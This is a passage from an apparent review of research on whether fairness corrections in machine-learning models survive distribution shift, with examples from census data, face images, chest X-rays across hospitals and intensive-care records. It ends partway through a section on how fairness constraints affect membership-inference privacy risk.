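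Many fairness methods bring the groups' average losses together on the training data. They do nothing to ensure that the losses respond equally when the data change. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, attribute the reopening of gaps to this difference in response, which depends on how sharply the loss surface curves. If we ignore the surface's slope,

loss after a shift ≈ loss before + ½ × curvature × (size of shift)²

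Suppose two groups both have an average loss of 0.30, but the curvature is 1 for the majority and 4 for the minority. A shift of size 0.5 raises the majority's loss to 0.43 and the minority's to 0.80. A model that was fair by this measure becomes very unfair, although the shift is the same for both groups.

Wang and colleagues state that curvature is often much larger for the minority group, which would make sense if a model has fitted a small group's few records too closely. They report no measurements of it, however, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Their proposed remedy, curvature matching (CUMA), adds two terms to the usual loss. One rewards the network for preventing a second network from guessing people's groups from its internal representation. The other penalises differences between the two groups' distributions of curvature. (The paper defines curvature by changes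 to the model's weights but approximates it by changing the inputs, which is not the same thing.)

They trained networks on the Adult data and tested them on census records from 2014 and 2015. The gap below is the equalized-odds gap between men and women, the sum of its two component gaps. AdvDebias and LAFTR are standard methods that also train against a network that predicts people's groups.

| Method | Accuracy, Adult | Gap, Adult | Gap, 2014 | Gap, 2015 |
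|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 86.1% | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| LAFTR | 86.0% | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| AdvDebias | 85.2% | 5.9 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| CUMA | 85.3% | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

By 2015, LAFTR had lost its whole advantage over the unconstrained network. AdvDebias kept about half of its advantage, or less if a second table in the paper is right to list its 2015 gap as 12.4 points. CUMA had the smallest gap throughout, but that gap grew by 3.4 points between Adult and 2015, more than LAFTR's 2.8. CUMA was therefore still the fairest in 2015 mainly because its gap on Adult was so small.

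Inflation also explains part of the shift in this test. According to Ding and colleagues, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile in 1994, but about 37% of the people in their 2018 data earned more than that. If Wang and colleagues kept the same cutoff, the "high earner" label covered a larger share of people in the later data.

The evidence for curvature matching is better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The networks learned to predict sex from photographs of young people, with "chubby" as the protected attribute. LAFTR's gap widened from 31.0 points on the original test images to 35.9 on older faces and 37.5 on heavily compressed images. CUMA's gap rose from 31.5 points to only 33.3 and 33.1. The unconstrained network's gap rose from 37.4 points to 40.5 and 43.0, but it was more accurate than CUMA on the original test images, at 85.8% compared with 80.3%.

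On a third data set, which describes US communities and their crime rates, the unconstrained model's gap by racial composition was 63 points and CUMA's was 28. Adding a little random noise to the test data barely changed either gap. All the fairness methods reduced accuracy on this data set, from 89.1% to about 85%.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy only on unshifted data. This omission is important because a network could match the groups' curvature by making the majority's predictions as fragile as the minority's. A shift would then lower accuracy for both groups without opening a gap between them. Equal curvature also gives no protection if the shift is larger for one group than the other.

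### Small changes to a model's weights

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, start from a simple inequality:

new gap ≤ old gap + change in group A's average prediction + change in group B's average prediction

If the averages move from 52% and 50% to 58% and 45%, the gap grows from 2 points to 13, which is the limit given by adding the original gap to the two groups' shifts (2 + 6 + 5). To keep the new gap small, a developer therefore needs a small gap in training and a stable average within each group.

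The developer can't see the new population during training, so the method uses changes to the model's weights as a stand-in for changes in the data. For each group, it looks for the small weight change that would most raise the group's average prediction, then penalises that rise. Jiang and colleagues justify this by arguing that, for any shift in the data, some change in the weights has the same effect on the average loss. This equivalence is weak, because two models can have the same average loss and treat the groups quite differently, and nothing guarantees that a real shift corresponds to a small weight change. The penalty also discourages averages that rise by the same amount in both groups, even though this wouldn't change the gap between them.

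They tested the method, robust fairness regularisation (RFR), on Ding and colleagues' data, with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives accuracy and the demographic-parity gap on the new data, averaged over five runs. The simple penalty in the second row applies only to the gap on the training data. The adversarial method trains the model against a network that predicts people's sex.

| Method | Income, 2016 to 2018 | Income, Michigan to California | Employment, Michigan to California |
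|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 77.8%, gap 3.3 | 75.6%, gap 5.2 | 79.0%, gap 0.7 |
| Simple penalty | 77.7%, gap 2.1 | 75.5%, gap 2.9 | 75.3%, gap 0.4 |
| Adversarial | 75.9%, gap 2.4 | 73.4%, gap 1.0 | 77.6%, gap 0.6 |
| RFR | 77.5%, gap 1.4 | 74.6%, gap 1.4 | 78.8%, gap 0.4 |

Every constrained model in the table has a smaller gap on the new data than the unconstrained one. On the income task, the simple penalty reduced the gap by over a third with almost no loss of accuracy. On employment, it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points while narrowing a gap that was already below one point. RFR did well throughout, but it didn't always have the smallest gap, despite the paper's statement that it consistently outperforms the other methods. The adversarial network was fairer but less accurate after the move from Michigan to California.

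These figures don't show how much the gaps widened again, because the comparison has no matching results from the original year or state. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues resampled the Adult data to create three strengths of shift. The unconstrained network's accuracy stayed at about 82% and its gap at about 15 points in all three. RFR reduced the gap to 0.4 points at the mildest setting and 1.8 at the strongest, where the adversarial method reduced it to 1.3. Jiang and colleagues say RFR did worse under stronger shifts because it relies on an approximation that works best for mild ones.

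### Training for the group with the highest loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group counts for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

ordinary training: minimise the sum over groups of (share of group × loss of group)

group DRO: minimise the largest loss of any group

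In practice, the training algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, updates the model on the weighted loss, and repeats. The groups are often combinations of a label and an attribute, such as blond men.

Group DRO is a fairness intervention because it helps the group the model serves worst, though it doesn't require equal rates. It also protects against subpopulation shift, where the mix of groups changes. If error within each group stays the same, the overall error for any mix of the groups is a weighted average of their errors, so it can't exceed the worst group's error. Lowering that error therefore lowers the upper bound on overall error for every mix.

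*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) compares group DRO with ordinary training on six data sets, four of which are in the table. In this version of CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour, and sex is the spuriously correlated attribute. CivilComments tests whether models recognise toxic comments about different groups. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of the test population that would have to be replaced with examples from the group where the ordinary model does worst for group DRO to be at least as accurate overall.

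| Data | Ordinary: average, worst group | Group DRO: average, worst group | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.6%, 47.2% | 92.3%, 81.4% | 9% |
| CivilComments | 92.1%, 57.3% | 89.4%, 69.7% | 18% |
| Adult | 84.3%, 71.2% | 82.1%, 78.9% | 22% |
| Waterbirds | 97.2%, 62.3% | 93.1%, 73.8% | 26% |

Across all six data sets, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.2 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 8 to 34 points. It is clearly worthwhile on CelebA, where a modest change in the population is enough for the gain to outweigh this loss. On Waterbirds, it is worthwhile only if a developer expects a large change or cares about the worst group for its own sake.

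The method needs group labels during training, and the labeled groups must include those that will matter at test time. It offers no such guarantee when the data change within a group, such as when a model trained on photographs is tested on drawings.

### Faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 face images in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image. The researchers trained models on three styles and tested them on the fourth, then averaged the results over the four choices of test style.

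Six recent methods that aim for both fairness and good performance on new styles were 75% to 82% accurate at predicting whether a face was elderly. Their demographic-parity gaps between men and women ranged from 12.5 to about 15 points. Five ordinary fairness methods had gaps of only 7 to 9 points when trained and tested on a random mixture of all four styles. Fairness therefore seems harder to achieve on unseen styles, although the two sets of results came from different methods.

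The fairness tests include no unconstrained model. This matters because a well-tuned ordinary model can match or beat specialised fairness methods, according to *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). In a separate test of performance on new styles, an ordinary model predicted the age label with 88% accuracy, higher than any of the six fair methods, but Lin and colleagues don't report its fairness gap. Despite the high accuracy, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 26 out of 100, probably because few faces were elderly and the model missed many of them.

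Group DRO did badly on the new styles. It predicted sex with 55.8% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for ordinary training. The two methods were almost equally accurate at predicting age, but group DRO's F1 score was below 4, which suggests that it hardly ever identified an elderly face correctly. The software that Lin and colleagues used treats each training style as a group, so this version focused on the style with the worst results rather than the people with the worst results. Two other standard methods did even worse at predicting sex, so poor tuning may also be to blame. Still, the result shows that worst-group training does not always make models robust to distribution shift.

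### Whether fairness and shift are the same problem

Mehta makes the bolder claim that unfairness, spurious correlations and shifts in group proportions can be equivalent, so a remedy for one should work for another. His common measure is the conditional mutual information between a model's decisions and an attribute, given the true label. This is how much knowing a person's group helps predict the model's decision when the correct answer is already known. It is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

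According to Mehta's main theorem, a model's worst-group accuracy is nearly the same on two problems that have nearly the same value of this measure. The difference in accuracy is at most of order √ε/η, where ε is the difference in the measure and η is the overlap between the two populations' features. Mehta states the theorem for two possible labels, a smooth loss, an overlap above roughly 0.2, and an attribute that doesn't itself cause the label.

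The theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose a coin toss assigns each loan applicant to one of two groups, and a bank's classifier is right about every applicant in one town. In a second town, half the repayers and half the defaulters resemble those in the first, but the rest look different and the classifier is wrong about all of them. The classifier's decisions are unrelated to group in either town, so the measure is zero in both, and the overlap is 0.5. The theorem implies that worst-group accuracy is the same in both towns, but it is 100% in the first and 50% in the second. The measure captures only whether a model treats the groups identically, which an inaccurate model can also do.

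A corollary converts the strength of a spurious correlation, α, into an imbalance ratio of (1 + α)/(1 − α) when the two labels are equally common. If 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones have some attribute, α is 0.8 and the ratio is 9 to 1, which is the ratio of positives to negatives among examples with that attribute. The formula therefore describes one data set in two ways and doesn't show that two different problems are equally hard. It also relies on the two percentages adding up to 100%. With 90% and 50%, it gives 2.3 to 1, but the true ratio is 1.8 to 1.

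The abstract reports that the predicted equivalences hold to within 3% in worst-group accuracy, but only three of the six pairs of supposedly equivalent problems differed by less than 3 points (1.9, 2.3 and 2.7). The other three differed by 3.7, 5.1 and 5.8 points. All six differences were within about half a point of the predicted ones, but that is a separate claim. The measured differences are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. CelebA and CivilComments differ by 5.1 points in this test, but by between 10 and 12 points for all four training methods in the paper's main comparison. When Mehta reduced the overlap from 0.65 to 0.25 in a controlled experiment, the difference grew from 3.5 points to 9.2.

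Makar and D'Amour proved a sounder but narrower link between fairness and distribution shift. Equalized odds keeps error constant under one kind of shift, when the label causes the features. Mehta's results don't extend that link to fairness and robustness in general.

### Errors in the records used to measure fairness

Test data can also differ from reality because the records are wrong or incomplete. Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examine three such problems. Proxy labels record a substitute for the outcome of interest, such as a new conviction instead of a new crime. Selection bias leaves some people out, such as the applicants a bank refused. Finally, a separate policy can affect outcomes, as when a bank charges one group higher interest, which causes more people in that group to default. By their count, 61% of the realistic benchmark data sets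 in fairness research have all three problems.

The bank example from the opening section shows why the choice of fairness measure matters. With a threshold of 0.4 for group B, the bank approves 18 of that group's 20 repayers, which matches group A's true-positive rate of 90%. Suppose the bank refused seven people in group B who are labeled "default" but would have repaid. Correcting their labels changes fewer than 5% of the 150 labels, but it lowers group B's true-positive rate to 18 of 27, or 67%, and widens the equal-opportunity gap from zero to 23 points. The demographic-parity gap stays at 8 points, because approval rates don't depend on the labels.

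Omitting people from the data can distort both measures. If the data leave out eight repayers in group B who were refused loans, about 5% of the full population, the true equal-opportunity gap is 26 points. The measured demographic-parity gap is 8 points and the true one is 15, a much smaller error than for equal opportunity.

Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of calculation. An auditor draws a diagram of what causes what and sets a limit on the amount of bias, and a program searches for the largest fairness gap compatible with the recorded data. They applied it to 14 data sets, training three types of model under each of six fairness constraints, for 18 classifiers per data set. Every measure except demographic parity was highly sensitive to plausible amounts of bias, and predictive parity was generally the most fragile. For a model trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds, the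 gap could reach its maximum possible value if 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing.

These are worst cases, and knowing how the errors arise can narrow them a great deal. For example, suppose that everyone recorded as reoffending did reoffend, and that within each group the police are equally likely to miss any reoffender. Then the false-negative rate calculated from the flawed records is exactly right, however many reoffenders the police miss.

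The analysis concerns how well an auditor can know a model's fairness gap. It includes no unconstrained models for comparison, so it can't show whether a constraint makes a model more or less robust. It also doesn't show that demographic parity is the safest choice under every kind of change, since label shift can widen the demographic parity gap while leaving the equal-opportunity gap at zero.

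## Evidence from hospitals: do fair medical models stay fair at new sites?

Fairness corrections for medical models usually work at the hospital that supplied the training data, but their effect at other hospitals is hard to predict. The models that are fairest at the first hospital are also the fairest elsewhere for some diseases, but are among the least fair for others. Adding training images has worked better so far, although most of the evidence for this comes from a few public data sets.

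### Demographic shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model takes a demographic shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation, treating signs of a patient's age, sex or race as evidence of disease. Neural networks can detect these attributes in X-rays far better than radiologists can. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such shortcuts make models unfair and whether removing them helps at other hospitals.

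The researchers used about 850,000 chest X-rays from six public collections: MIMIC-CXR (Boston), CheXpert (Stanford), NIH and SIIM (both Bethesda), PadChest (Alicante) and VinDr (Hanoi). They trained their main models on the Boston images, each for one of four tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or recognising an X-ray with no finding. Combining the four tasks with four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts gave 3,456 models.

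One of the six methods was ordinary training. Two gave more weight to neglected groups, either by resampling the data or by using group DRO. Two more, DANN and CDANN, trained the model against a network that predicts patients' groups. DANN did this across all patients, and CDANN did it within each diagnosis. The sixth averaged the model's weights over the course of training, which is a general method for improving robustness that doesn't take groups into account.

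Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information a model encoded by freezing its internal features and training a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them. They measured fairness by comparing how often the model missed illness in different groups. For example, they compared the share of enlarged hearts it failed to detect in patients over 80 with the share it failed to detect in those aged 18 to 40.

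Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute for which the paper reports them. This pattern fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model can encode a patient's age without using it to predict disease.

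At the training hospital, ordinary models had an age gap of about 20 points in detecting enlarged hearts. Two corrections, Group DRO and DANN, could close it with little change in AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. But on the no-finding task, fairer models had lower precision and larger differences in calibration between groups.

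The pattern was similar for eye images. The rate of missed retinopathy differed by 43 percentage points between age groups, and corrections reduced this gap with little loss in performance. In skin images the gaps were below 2 points, so there was little to correct.

### From Boston to other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on the other five collections combined. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the age gap in Boston and the age gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had positive ones below 0.5.

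Combining the outside collections makes these figures harder to interpret. Patients over 80 account for 23% of the images in the Spanish collection but 1% of those from NIH, so a difference between age groups could partly be a difference between hospitals. This can't explain the collapsed-lung result, though, because CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race.

A gap can also open at a new site when a model had almost none at the original one. For one model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding, the share of sick patients wrongly classified as healthy differed by only 0.1 points between the sexes there. In Boston, that share rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 points among men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Correcting the model further at Stanford would not have helped, because there was almost no gap left to close.

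### Choosing a model for a new hospital

A developer with data from only one hospital must choose a model without seeing how it performs at the next. The obvious rule is to pick the model with the smallest fairness gap among those that are accurate enough. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with seven others in 42 settings, each combining an outside dataset, a task and an attribute. They measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the fairest available model's. A developer could identify that fairest model only with data from the new hospital.

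Choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' groups gave smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the fairest Boston models from each training method, the one trained with DANN had the smallest gaps at other hospitals, much smaller than those of the ordinarily trained model. Removing demographic information can therefore improve fairness at new hospitals on average, even though a small gap at the first hospital is a poor guide to the gap at the next.

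Chance may explain part of the advantage. Each task and attribute had 216 models, so the smallest measured gap is probably small partly by luck, and that part won't carry over to new patients. The amount of demographic information in a model's features may be a steadier measure.

The reported P values, one of them about 10⁻⁹⁴, make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test can't produce a value that small from 42 settings, so it must have compared the 1,000 random resamples of those settings, and researchers can generate as many resamples as they like. The settings also overlap, since they all use models trained in Boston, and only eight involve race.

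There are also reasons not to remove demographic information everywhere. Sex directly causes some differences in disease, as with breast cancer, and Yang and colleagues accept that a model should take sex into account in such cases. Penalising differences between the sexes across all patients can also backfire, as it did in Makar and D'Amour's X-ray experiment. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can itself create bias. Its X-ray experiment deletes half the images of women with the disease from the training and test data, so the disease is rarer among women in both. This is a fair test of the general claim, but it doesn't involve a new hospital, so it doesn't contradict the finding about DANN.

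### Several shifts at once

The theorems about changed populations mostly assume that only one thing changes. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) checked this assumption in two medical applications and found that it failed in both.

The first was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. It learned from 12,024 cases at 17 US sites, where its accuracy differed by at most about 1 point between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was almost 13 points.

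To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal diagram in which age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. They then tested whether each variable differed between the sites in ways its causes could not explain. To test the skin conditions, for example, they reweighted the patients so that both sites had the same mix of ages and sexes, then compared how common each condition was. Every part of the data had shifted. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed in frequency after the reweighting, and the photographs differed even among similar patients with the same condition.

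The second application predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. The model was trained on 17,641 patients in general units and tested on 10,442 patients in cardiac units at the same Boston hospital. The two groups differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. These shifts probably occurred together because they all depend on why the patients were admitted, which was not an input to the model.

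Here the researchers also tested a fairness correction. They adjusted the model's predictions after training to achieve equalized odds between age groups.

| Gap between age groups | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 7 points | 0.8 points | About 7 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds | Not reported | Almost zero | 5 points | 16 points |

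In the cardiac units, the corrected model was less fair than the uncorrected one, possibly because the original gap ran in the opposite direction there. Patients aged 45 to 64 had worse predictions than other age groups in the general units but better ones in the cardiac units, so an adjustment in their favour would have narrowed the first gap and widened the second. A similar correction for demographic parity also failed to transfer, though it made the gap only slightly worse.

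Existing remedies did not fit these cases. One approach keeps only the features whose relationships stay the same at both sites. It can't be used when the site directly affects how common the outcome is, as in dermatology. In intensive care, it would have left the model with no features. Other methods adapt the model to each new site, but they generally need data from that site and produce a separate model for each. Correcting the model at the original site has a guarantee mainly when only the demographic mix changes.

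The diagnostic tests can miss a real shift when there are few patients, so finding no shift doesn't show that a correction will transfer. The results also depend on the causal diagram, which the researchers drew from their own assumptions.

### Ranking patients and setting thresholds

Errors at a decision threshold can differ between groups even when a model ranks the patients in each group equally well. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how often this happens. They built 117 chest X-ray models, using nine image networks and 13 findings, and applied each model's single threshold to all patients at all hospitals.

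In the pooled hospital data, the typical model's false-positive rates differed by 21 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. Within single hospitals, the gap was 12 points in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Pooling exaggerated the gap because the hospitals had different racial mixes. For instance, all the Hispanic patients came from Boston.

Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC, while the difference in false-positive rates was significant in 107 of the 117 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The tests would typically have missed AUROC differences below about 8 points in Boston and 6.5 at Stanford, so the models may still rank patients better in one racial group than another. But the results suggest that a hospital could reduce much of the racial gap in false-positive rates by changing thresholds, without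 retraining the model. In 64 models, however, age groups also differed significantly in AUROC, and changing thresholds can't correct that.

Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any correction. Schrouff and colleagues' intensive-care result suggests that a hospital should set each group's threshold using data from its own patients, because adjustments learned elsewhere can backfire. This requires labelled local data that includes each patient's group.

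### Adding and altering images

The corrections described so far change how a model learns from a fixed set of images or how it uses its scores. Developers can also change the set itself, for example by training a generative model on real scans and using it to make synthetic ones.

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested synthetic training images in three medical specialities. For chest X-rays, they trained on CheXpert and tested on CheXpert and NIH. Synthetic images raised the average AUROC on NIH by 5.2% relative to the baseline and cut the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The racial gap fell by 31.7% at the training hospital, but the NIH data do not include race, so it is unknown whether that improvement carried over.

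For skin images, the researchers deliberately limited one sex to 100 training examples. With synthetic images to fill the shortage, the model detected dangerous conditions 27% more often on data like its training set and 64% more often on Australian data, where the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. Part of this improvement may come from the generative model's training data, which included unlabelled images from the outside populations, whereas in the X-ray experiment it included none from the outside hospital. The third speciality was cancer detection in tissue slides, where "fairness" meant equal accuracy across hospitals rather than across groups of people.

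Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, ran a larger test. They trained a generator on Boston X-rays and their reports to produce images for a given diagnosis, age, sex and race. They used it to make 565,154 images with a more even racial mix, trained classifiers on these, and then continued training on 66,000 real ones. The table compares these classifiers with ones trained only on the real images. Gaps are the differences, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served groups defined by sex and age. Underdiagnosis means declaring a sick patient healthy.

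| Test data | AUROC, real only | AUROC, with synthetic | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, with synthetic | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training site) | 0.772 | 0.798 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.732 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 43.4 | 34.6 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.726 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.781 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 60.3 | 49.0 |

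AUROC rose and underdiagnosis gaps narrowed at every site. No correction in Yang and colleagues' study achieved both so consistently. The AUROC gap widened by 2 points on PadChest, the Spanish dataset, but this is well within the margin of error. The remaining gaps are very large. Even after the intervention, the underdiagnosis rates of the best- and worst-served groups in PadChest differ by 49 points.

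The benefit in this experiment could have come from having more images rather than from demographic balance, because all the classifiers trained on synthetic images used the balanced set. Lotfinia and colleagues provide some evidence that balance alone does little. They trained some image networks on a racially balanced subset of the Boston X-rays, which they made by discarding most of the data, and the racial differences in false-positive rates persisted.

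Other recent results are mixed. *FairGen* (2026), which also generates synthetic medical images, reports competitive accuracy on three outside data sets, but some fairness measures improved while others worsened. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced a network's final layer with a set of decision trees and used active learning, in which the developer selects the most informative examples to train on. The combination reduced bias more than the alternatives on CheXpert and MIMIC, both in and out of distribution.

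An easier method is to distort the existing images. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, sheared, shrank and warped Boston X-rays to make patients' demographics harder for networks to recognise. The gap in error rates fell from 5.5 to 5.2 points between racial groups, from 20.8 to 17.9 between age groups and from 2.7 to 2.1 between the sexes. These changes are much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and the AUROC gaps for age and sex widened slightly.

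The proposed mechanism is also doubtful for sex. Sex had the largest relative fall in the error gap, yet a network trained to recognise a patient's sex still did so almost perfectly after the distortion, with an AUROC of 0.986, down from 0.992. Wang and colleagues report that the distortion also reduced the demographic information in the models' features on CheXpert, which they used for outside validation. But their main fairness figures come from Boston, so they are weak evidence about new hospitals.

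### Why new images may help where constraints fail

A fairness constraint can redistribute a model's errors, but it can't give the model information that the training data lack. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart for younger patients but only one apart for older patients. With a threshold midway between the means in each group, the model detects 84% of sick younger patients and 69% of sick older ones. The hospital can close this gap by lowering the threshold for older patients, but false alarms among healthy older patients then rise from 31% to 50%. If the model instead learned from extra images to distinguish sick from healthy patients as accurately in the older group as in the younger one, it would detect 84% of sick older patients with a false alarm rate of 16%.

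Better separation alone doesn't make fairness last, though. If another hospital's scanner lowered older patients' scores by half a standard deviation, detection would fall back to 69% with either approach, and the gap would reopen. To prevent this, the scores have to stay the same when the scanner changes. Varied training images might teach the model to ignore differences between scanners. Ktena and colleagues report signs of this kind of effect in their skin images, where synthetic examples seemed to bring the populations closer together and make the model rely less on spurious correlations.

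Synthetic images can only add information that their generator has already learned. That information may come from unlabelled scans, written reports or a much larger collection of ordinary pictures, as it did for Moroianu and colleagues' generator. But if the generator has seen few patients of some kind, it may reproduce only a few forms of a disease in those patients, or get them wrong. Ktena and colleagues warn that a poor generator could make bias worse, and they recommend synthetic images only as a complement to collecting real ones.

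### Retrospective tests and patients in care

All these studies test models on stored records, which is enough to refute the idea that a model made fair at one hospital will be fair at the next, but not to estimate how often fairness fails to carry over in practice. The chest X-ray studies repeatedly use the same collections, especially MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used new hospitals. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, the initial training of one image network included 91% of the test X-rays, though not their diagnoses.

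Label errors of the kind that Fawkes and colleagues analysed could also distort the measured gaps, because software extracted many of the diagnoses in these collections from radiologists' reports and the hospitals defined some conditions differently. Yang and colleagues also chose decision thresholds separately for each data set. If they did this for the outside collections too, their tests relied on labelled data that a hospital adopting the model might not have.

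Researchers do not routinely test medical models on data from outside hospitals, even using stored records. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that 27 tested their models at an outside centre, where accuracy typically fell by 6.4 points. Only 11 checked fairness between groups of mothers, and none validated a fairness correction prospectively, on patients who arrived after the researchers had fixed their plan. Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of medical AI.

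Equal error rates need not lead to equal care, because doctors may follow a model's advice for some groups and override it for others. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* adds that patient populations change over the years and that clinicians may distrust a model that performs unevenly. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* cites evidence that a model's fairness can also change over time. Schrouff and colleagues suggest running a model at the new hospital without letting it influence treatment, which would let staff measure its errors in each group before it affected anyone's care.

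## Studies that measure several properties of one model

Reviews and benchmarks that cover several properties do not find that fairness consistently helps or harms the others. Fairness interventions seem to make some attacks easier and others harder. One well-studied attack is an attempt to guess whose records a model was trained on, and whether fairness interventions make it easier or harder depends on the type of model and the attacker's method.

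### A review of side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. They covered seven defences, including adversarial training and group fairness constraints, and eight risks. They searched Google Scholar, focused on leading venues and followed citations from the papers they found. They found no studies for 14 pairs of defence and risk.

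Overfitting and memorisation are two proposed shared causes of these side effects. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when it gets that record right only because it trained on it. For example, if a model classifies an unusual applicant correctly 95% of the time when the applicant's record was in the training data and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the difference of 65 percentage points measures memorisation.

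The review lists factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the training set and the distance between records and the decision boundary. To predict a side effect, a reader looks up how the defence changes a factor and how that factor changes the risk. For example, fairness constraints bring training records closer to the boundary, so a fair model should be easier to attack. The entries for group fairness are:

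| Risk | Effect of group fairness | Evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Higher risk | One work, on distance to the boundary |
| Poisoned training data | Higher risk | Four works |
| Guessing who was in the training data | Higher risk | Two works |
| Guessing a person's race or sex | Lower risk | A proof and experiments, with one exception |
| Guessing the make-up of the training data | In conflict | Resampling hinders the attack but widens gaps between groups |
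| Reconstructing a person's record | Lower risk | The review's own experiment |
| Copying the model | Unknown | None |

The entry for altered inputs relies on the work of Tran and colleagues. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) cites the same work when it states that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training data while group fairness brings it closer. The two reviews therefore add no independent evidence for the result, which Tran and colleagues obtained using the labels as the protected groups. In Rivas and Frank's census experiment, where the groups were not the labels, the fairness constraint barely changed the damage from an attack.

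The framework also can't always predict whether a fairness intervention will raise or lower a risk. Fair models rely more on stable features, which should make it harder to guess who was in the training data, but their training records lie closer to the decision boundary, which should make it easier. Duddu and colleagues recommend using expert knowledge to decide which factor dominates in such conflicts, so the framework can explain either result after the fact. They acknowledge that it describes correlations, not causes.

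One study tested a prediction that nobody had studied before, that a fair model would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output. It trained a network on census data with ten features, using a method that stops a second network from guessing people's race or sex from the predictions. As predicted, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 features, the fairness method added little protection because the attack already worked about as badly on the ordinary model as it had on the fair one with ten features. Reconstruction error was between 0.93 and 0.95 for both models.

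A broader test requires running many attacks and defences on the same models. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) provide a software library for this in *Amulet*, and they note that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the proposed factors. The library's only fairness method is the one from the reconstruction experiment, so researchers who want to compare rate constraints or threshold adjustments would have to add them first.

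### Guessing who was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Revealing this can itself be harmful. For example, if a model was trained only on people convicted of crimes, membership reveals a conviction. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses "member" if the model's loss on the record, a measure of how poorly its prediction fits, is below some threshold. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

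Privacy is a different property from robustness, but studying it is another way to test whether good properties reinforce one another. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that fairness reduced privacy for the people whom the original model served worst. They trained decision trees with and without an equalized-odds constraint on law school, bank marketing and COMPAS records. Their attacker used the best-performing threshold for each combination of group and true label, so the results estimate what a very strong attacker could do.

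The table shows the law school results for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, which made up 2.7% of the data, or about 225 training records. The limit is the largest equalized-odds gap that training allowed.

| Limit | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack accuracy |
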